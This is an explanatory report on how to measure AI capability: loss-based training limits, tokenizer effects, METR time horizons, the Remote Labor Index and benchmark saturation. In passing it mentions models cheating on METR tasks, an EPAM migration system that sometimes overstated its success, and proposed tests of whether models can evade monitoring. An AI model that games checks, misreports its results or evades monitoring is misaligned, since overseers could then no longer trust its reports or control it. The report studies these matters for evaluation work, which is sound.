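The measurements themselves could be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a test on code might exaggerate general progress. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

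### How a tokenizer changes the loss

Suppose one model's tokenizer treats "chocolate" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 1/4. The penalty is $\ln 4 = 1.386$. A second model's tokenizer splits the word into "choc" and "olate". This model gives "choc" a probability of 1/4 and then gives "olate" a probability of 1, so its total penalty is also 1.386, but its average over the two tokens is 0.693. Its perplexity is therefore 2 instead of 4, although it is no better at predicting the word.

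The choice of tokenizer can change the loss per token by more than years of progress have. If two models each have a total loss of 60 nats on the same 100-character passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 60 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75 nats. That gap is slightly larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that began to solve open mathematical problems.

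In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they should. OpenAI's change of tokenizer would have had the opposite effect. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so without a correction GPT-4o would have looked worse relative to GPT-4 than it was.

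An easy remedy is to divide the total penalty by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. In the example, both models then have a loss of 0.6 nats per character. But this doesn't help when the companies use different texts, since a repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a varied one. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

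### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He also warns that one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own code.

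His main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, both report these values:

| Model | Prediction loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
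| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is a harder case for OpenAI's proposal because it had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

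Outsiders can't reproduce AECI scores, but Epoch's public index shows the same pattern. GPT-4 scores 126 on it and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155, but Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

Kaplan's table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both lacked the reasoning training that went into o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss may rank models fairly well when their later training is similar, which is a much narrower use than comparing all models.

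The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could change its training methods in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route. His reason, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In his article, Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

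He would track loss but add three other measures: an index of capability after all training, like the ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the first is a candidate for a universal metric. The other two concern particular dangers, and two models with the same general capability could differ on both.

Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and check the figures. He connects the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

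### How much progress loss leaves out

Kaplan chose his pairs of models to illustrate a point, so they don't show how much progress the loss misses in general. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used every such model that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

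Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted a linear equation of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ is the number of points a model gains per year when its loss stays the same. He estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The record among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed loss increased 52% as fast as the record. The 95% interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%.

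If this result also held for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that it would. Companies under a limit would have a stronger reason to improve their models by other means, so the past rate of such improvement would underestimate the future rate. His data are also thin for such a broad conclusion. Restricting the analysis to one company's models can change the estimate substantially, although 52% stays within the margin of error in every variation he tried.

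The fit also supports using loss as a measure, because loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI among these models. The results were much the same for web text, code and miscellaneous material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI tested only on code. Loss is therefore quite informative about capability, but a buyer comparing two finished models would still need to know what was done to them after pretraining.

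### Gaming the measure

Developers who want to advertise a model have a reason to make it look better than it is, but a limit on how low loss can be would give them a reason to make it look worse. They could do this easily, even though a low loss on secret, unseen text is hard to fake.

Ivanov uses the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. Such a model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but a company could use a less obvious one, such as blending the model's probabilities half and half with a uniform distribution over all tokens. That would roughly halve the probability of most correct tokens and add up to 0.693 to the loss, enough to make a model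 with a loss of 0.76 look far worse than GPT-3.5. The tokens would keep the same ranking by probability, and anyone who knew the recipe could recover the original probabilities.

Larsen and colleagues suggest having competent auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. But they doubt that auditors could always distinguish concealment from legitimate training choices. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could make the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction less informative.

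They still favour the proposal, though less than some other ways of slowing development. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases of gaming, and companies could then amend the standard. They see the omission of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits rather than drop this one. But they think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. In that case, a limit on loss would not capture the most important development.

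They also worry that under a limit, companies would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal the unused discoveries, or a company that abandoned the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worth having unless faster progress later outweighs the time gained.

Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to settle disputes, and Pachocki does not name one in his essay. An independent tester would also need access that the public doesn't have. Ivanov could measure his 19 models because anyone can download their weights and read the probability of every token. For the base models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the only published curves come from the companies themselves.

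## Human working time and paid work as units of capability

The case for measuring AI in units of human work is that most people can picture a task that takes a programmer a day, but few could say what a model with an ECI of 174 or a loss of 0.69 can do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers working time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the general method capability anchoring. A tester estimates ability from test results, much as Epoch does for the ECI, then converts it into an outside quantity that people understand. The Lexile framework did something similar for reading before anyone applied the idea to AI. The drawback is that someone has to measure the outside quantity for every task. The ECI can include dozens of existing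 benchmarks because it skips that step.

### What METR measures and what readers make of it

METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). On its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR also says there that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

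Readers are largely responsible for the wider use of the number. Nguyen and Fithian cite a New York Times comparison with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor counts on chips. They also cite a proposal to treat METR's chart as an AI version of the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

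METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations defines a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes much faster than a person would.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, and timing them on tasks. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian count about four attempts on a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

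The people METR times on its tasks know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the code would probably be faster.

Next, METR runs each model six times on every task. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

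$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The number $\alpha$ is higher for stronger models, and $\beta$ sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the slope. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and $\ln 4 = 1.386$. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so $\beta = 1.386/2.45 \approx 0.57$. According to this curve, GPT-5 has a 36% chance of completing a task of about four and a half hours and a 64% chance of completing one of about 70 minutes.

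An employer who can't easily check a model's work would care more about the 80% figure, or a higher one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The chosen success rate also affects how far apart two models appear. GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than o3's at 50% success but only 25% longer at 80%.

The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve. METR explained in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that failures on very easy tasks can make this curve too shallow. For the newest models at the time, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

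A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular two-hour task may therefore get the same result on every attempt.

### The November 2026 update

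The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the earlier rate, the best horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

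Results are weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks mainly covers the kind of work where reinforcement learning is most effective.

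METR is also running short of tasks that are hard for the best models. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its announcement. A few weeks later, Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

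Timing people on longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, even if everyone succeeded. New tasks can also change what a time horizon means. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in March that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like those in the old suite. The 27-hour result doesn't show whether that guess was right, because it comes from harder tasks.

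Cotra also wonders whether the unit still makes sense for projects that take weeks. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at once. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide up, but several people can often share a month of software work, and they almost always share a project of several years. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80 hours of work could handle a project of any size, with other models acting as managers, and a longer horizon would add nothing. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues proposes instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

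### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic time axis, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it is, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

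The curve converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It was constrained never to slope downwards, so longer tasks could not count as easier, but the data otherwise determined its shape. It is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for a model.

The finding matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 is almost two doublings on METR's chart, but in the new fit, models at those two points differ only slightly in their chance of success at any task length. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores Nguyen and Fithian used, and much of the improvement came from these mid-range models. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed,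 and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability on these tasks well. The conversion into hours is its weak point, yet that conversion was the reason for preferring the chart to an abstract index. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those tested so far.

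The data are also a poor basis for forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted several trends to them, and four reasonable ones fitted about equally well. These four were similar over the past but gave very different forecasts.

### How reliable the human times are

METR treats each human time as exact in its calculation, even when it comes from a few people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another. A published horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

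The trend is more robust because it depends on ratios. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

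Another problem is that METR averages only the successful times. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer, but the average doesn't reflect this. Accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The failures also raise the question of what success rate to expect from a model. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that on long tasks models should have to match people's success rate rather than a fixed 50% or 80%. METR has given little weight to the human rate because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues that even imperfect human data make a better comparison than a fixed rate. It estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

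### An hour of other work

A universal metric would need an hour to mean roughly the same thing in every kind of work. METR tested several other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time is hardly useful as a measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

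Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and models did worse on the messier tasks in the original paper. Code can also pass every automatic check and still be unsuitable for its project. In later work, METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on such checks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that third parties extrapolated by converting ECI scores into METR's unit. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those observed at Google. The gap counts against the extrapolations more than against METR, which had already said that its tasks are unlike everyday work. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, an hour on METR's tasks is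 a poor substitute for an hour of research at a company.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that people have paid for. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs and launched it in October 2025. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

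The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

| Model | Automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
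| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise reflects both better models and the stronger scaffolding used in the mid-2026 tests. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A buyer with the same model and weaker scaffolding might see a lower rate.

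The index avoids two weaknesses of the time horizon. Its tasks come from a real market, and people judge the finished work, so a model can't succeed just by passing an automatic check. But a project that is nearly good enough earns no credit, even if a professional could fix it in ten minutes. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, which involve colleagues and knowledge of the organisation.

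The automation rate gives a $50 project the same weight as a $5,000 one, so a model could complete 40% of the projects but earn only a small part of the total value of all projects. Weighting by price would fix this, but prices depend on supply as well as difficulty. If AI made a kind of design work cheap, the same ability would be worth fewer dollars the next year, even though the work was no easier.

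Like other benchmarks, the index can saturate. Its top score has risen more than sixteenfold since launch, to 41.3%, but the maximum of 100% is less than two and a half times that.

### Time saved and real use

Both measures test what a model can do alone, but many people work with one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that measured the benefit of a better assistant. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

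On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed almost four times as many projects as Opus 4.6, though with different scaffolding. Both comparisons measure models against human work, but they differ considerably on how much better one model is. A person can make up for a weaker model by correcting its mistakes, so the gap between two models may be smaller when people use them than when the models work alone. But the pilot involved only one task, and the ratio could be very different on another.

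Researchers can also measure the work people already give to AI. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report uses anonymised conversations to estimate how complex the tasks are, how much autonomy people give Claude, and how often it succeeds. This removes the need to invent tasks, but Anthropic gets the estimates by asking Claude itself about the transcripts. Users also choose what to ask, and if they give a better model harder work, its success rate could stay the same or fall. Success rates from real use therefore can't rank models unless the tasks are comparable.

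## The argument that metrics will keep multiplying

Composite indices, prediction loss and time horizons all have known flaws, which their supporters hope to fix. Sceptics think even a perfected version of one would not replace the others. They argue that a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a test to represent, and that tests become less useful over time and are replaced by new ones. Buyers, researchers and safety bodies also want to know different things, and developers choose which scores to publish. No organisation has both the power and the motive to impose one measure on everyone else.

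Different writers defend these claims, and some of the claims hold up much better than others.

### A model with no single purpose

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can cover all of "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because every benchmark is specific, finite and bound to some context. They compare benchmarks that claim such coverage to a museum in the Sesame Street storybook that inspired the paper's title. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but Grover, the Muppet who visits it, finds rooms for particular things, such as carrots, and a last door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

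Their two main examples predate today's chatbots. GLUE is a set of English language tests. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine, mostly for practical reasons such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of language understanding. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

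Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tests would make a general benchmark complete. Knowledge of English is fairly self-contained, so a test might cover it, but knowledge of the world is open-ended. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's objection to averaging scores across fields, which is that different tasks require different levels of accuracy. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for identifying irises, but identifying mushrooms to eat requires at least 99%. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis.

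The natural reply is that a finite sample can represent something much larger, as when pollsters estimate a national vote from a thousand people. Dhar and colleagues share much of the scepticism but still want a broad measure. They reject "intelligence" as the thing to measure, partly because models that do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not reliably the ones people prefer on Chatbot Arena. They also reject a fixed list of tasks worth mastering. But they defend averaging over a wide range of tasks, and argue that using $n$ independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred tasks would give about a tenth of the error of one.

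That works only if someone draws the tasks at random from the uses that matter, which is not how GLUE's tasks were chosen. The sample size is also the number of tasks, so a suite of ten tasks with a million questions each is still a sample of ten, and another million questions on those tasks would reveal little about an eleventh. Pollsters also have a list of voters, whereas nobody has a list of everything people do with AI models, and that list would change whenever the models improved.

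Dhar and colleagues' own proposal doesn't produce a single number either. They define a model's generality $\Gamma_M$ by how tightly its successes cluster along a scale of difficulty $h$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_M^2} = \int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h-\mu_M)^2\,dh$$

Here $\psi_M(h)$ is the model's success rate at difficulty $h$, and $\mu_M$ is the average difficulty weighted by success. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another does the same up to difficulty 4. The integral is 1/12 for the weaker model and 64/12 for the stronger one, so the weaker model's generality is eight times as high. The formula rewards a clean cut-off at any difficulty, so readers would need at least one more number to tell which model can do more.

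### Letting users set the weights

Two studies from 2026 turn the objection into a practical method. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes on 53 models from Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than a thousand were just greetings such as "hi there", and people still picked a winner for 79% of them. Users asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry".

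Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking of the models with the overall ranking. In data processing and analysis, the rank correlation was only 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Another model, minimax-m1, was 19th overall and first in mathematics. The researchers also built a tool that lets users select and weight categories and see the resulting ranking, so a bank and a games studio could get different top models from the same votes.

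Their results also give some support to a general ranking. Correlations were above 0.93 in applied engineering, home maintenance and server administration. Even 0.60 is well above zero, and some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset. Someone who knew only the overall ranking could usually make a decent guess about the ranking in a category, but would guess poorly for Claude on data processing.

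In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at the technology company EPAM Systems go further and test models inside complete applications. Their applications are a database migration tool, a chatbot that answers from documentation and an agent that automates customer support. The same configuration change improved the classification of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third. In the migration tests, they checked 216 converted pieces of a database against a real Oracle system and confirmed that 108 were correct. The system sometimes overstated its success.

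Some of these comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, and Grynets and colleagues decline to draw a universal ranking from them. They also assume that a team has already used general leaderboards to make a shortlist. This is an important concession, because a general metric could be the standard way to reduce hundreds of models to five, even if no sensible company used it to choose among the five.

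### Tests that wear out

The most systematic study of how benchmarks age is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the top models and are approaching the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores can't reliably separate the top models but aren't yet approaching that level, they call the benchmark stagnant, because a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

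Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the noise one would expect in that gap:

$$S_{\text{index}} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues set $n_{\text{eff}}$, which represents the size of the test, to the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.

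By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). That included 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the properties together. The figure for young benchmarks gives more reason to doubt that a test will last.

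Neither keeping the test questions secret nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a detectable difference. The result on secrecy is uncertain because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

The headline count depends heavily on the index's use of the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index treats the benchmark as having 100 questions, which gives expected noise of 4.4 percentage points and an index of 0.82, or "high". With all 10,000 questions counted, the noise is 0.44 points, the two-point gap is more than four times the noise, and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but more than 80% moved to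 a different band of saturation.

Test size is the other consistent predictor. Larger tests are less saturated, but that result is partly built into the formula. The formula also leaves out the second condition in the paper's definition, so five models that all scored 3% on a very hard test would count as saturating it.

Developers' own announcements provide evidence that doesn't depend on this index. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, fifteen dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two from before 2023. A fixed 80% threshold is crude, but these dates strongly suggest rapid turnover.

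Turnover can cause fragmentation because new tests, at least in programming, often measure something different instead of being harder versions of the old ones. *SLR-Eval* (2026) describes several. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem in existing code and checks the fix with automatic tests. FrontierCode assesses whether a project's maintainers could accept the change. ProgramBench has the model rebuild a whole program from its documentation. Ambig-SWE tests whether the model asks for details missing from its instructions. SLR-Eval itself has models review proposed designs for real software before any code exists, and the best of 23 agents scored 0.447 out of 1. A model could get much better at fixing reported problems without getting any better at questioning a bad design.

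Linked scales handle benchmark turnover well, since a comparison made with the method of Ho and colleagues can remain useful after every test that went into it has fallen out of use. However, Ho and colleagues left out systems built around one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, partly because they rarely have scores on anything else. Apart from that gap, turnover is the weakest reason to expect competing metrics.

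### Different questions from different people

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps who uses benchmark scores. Customers rely on them as a stand-in for abilities they can't check themselves. Investors direct money towards high scorers. Regulators can't directly observe a model's abilities or its customers' satisfaction, so they depend on public scores, audits and incident reports. Journalists decide which results most people hear about.

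Dave and colleagues then simulated this market, with language models playing the AI companies, investors and regulators. The simulation had 51 types of customer, each needing a different mix of six abilities. Withholding the tests from developers brought most benchmark scores closer to customers' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The simulation can't show that real customers' needs differ this much, because Dave and colleagues built the differences in. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

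People with different questions can still share a measure. A family, a tax office and a heating engineer want to know different things about a house, but they all use its floor area, along with other information. A general score for AI models would be this useful only if it carried some information about nearly every use, which depends on how strongly the models' abilities are correlated.

### Scores that developers choose

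Selective publication is harder to fix because it can undermine a measure that everyone would otherwise accept. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use that benchmark less or not at all for its later models. The three companies they studied also had few benchmarks in common, which made them difficult to compare.

Much of this may have an innocent explanation, since a test that every model passes isn't worth reporting. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian developers' models get their strongest results. The omission may reflect saturation, cost or a wish to shape how the models look, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Whatever the reason,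 a buyer has no published figures for comparing GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 with the Indian models on those tests.

Developers can also have a good reason for secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found considerable differences in how developers report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It suggests that some developers may withhold sample questions because the questions could reveal information relevant to security. A safety body might approve of withholding them, but a researcher trying to check the score would not.

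*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of selection. Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best version is ordinary product development, but choosing the one with the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and random error typically moved each rating by 10 points. The highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, while a company that submitted only one version would not have its rating inflated in this way.

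Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The data are useful for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this, but their account of private testing is still a serious problem for the site. They say some of the faults arose gradually from concessions to large companies.

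Chatbot Arena had become the usual way to rank chatbots, so its problems are a warning to anyone who wants a universal metric. The more people trust a ranking, the more a company gains by climbing it, whether or not its model has improved. A successful metric would therefore need stronger protection than an obscure one. Singh and colleagues recommend banning companies from withdrawing scores and limiting how many private versions each company can test at a time, perhaps to three.

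Independent testing would help, but most published results have had no second check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party was often an independent leaderboard, so the figure doesn't measure how selectively developers report results, but it does show how rarely anyone can catch a mistake by comparing scores. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 had scores that differed by more than a 5% threshold.

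Missing details make such differences hard to resolve. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. When both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

### Who could impose one measure

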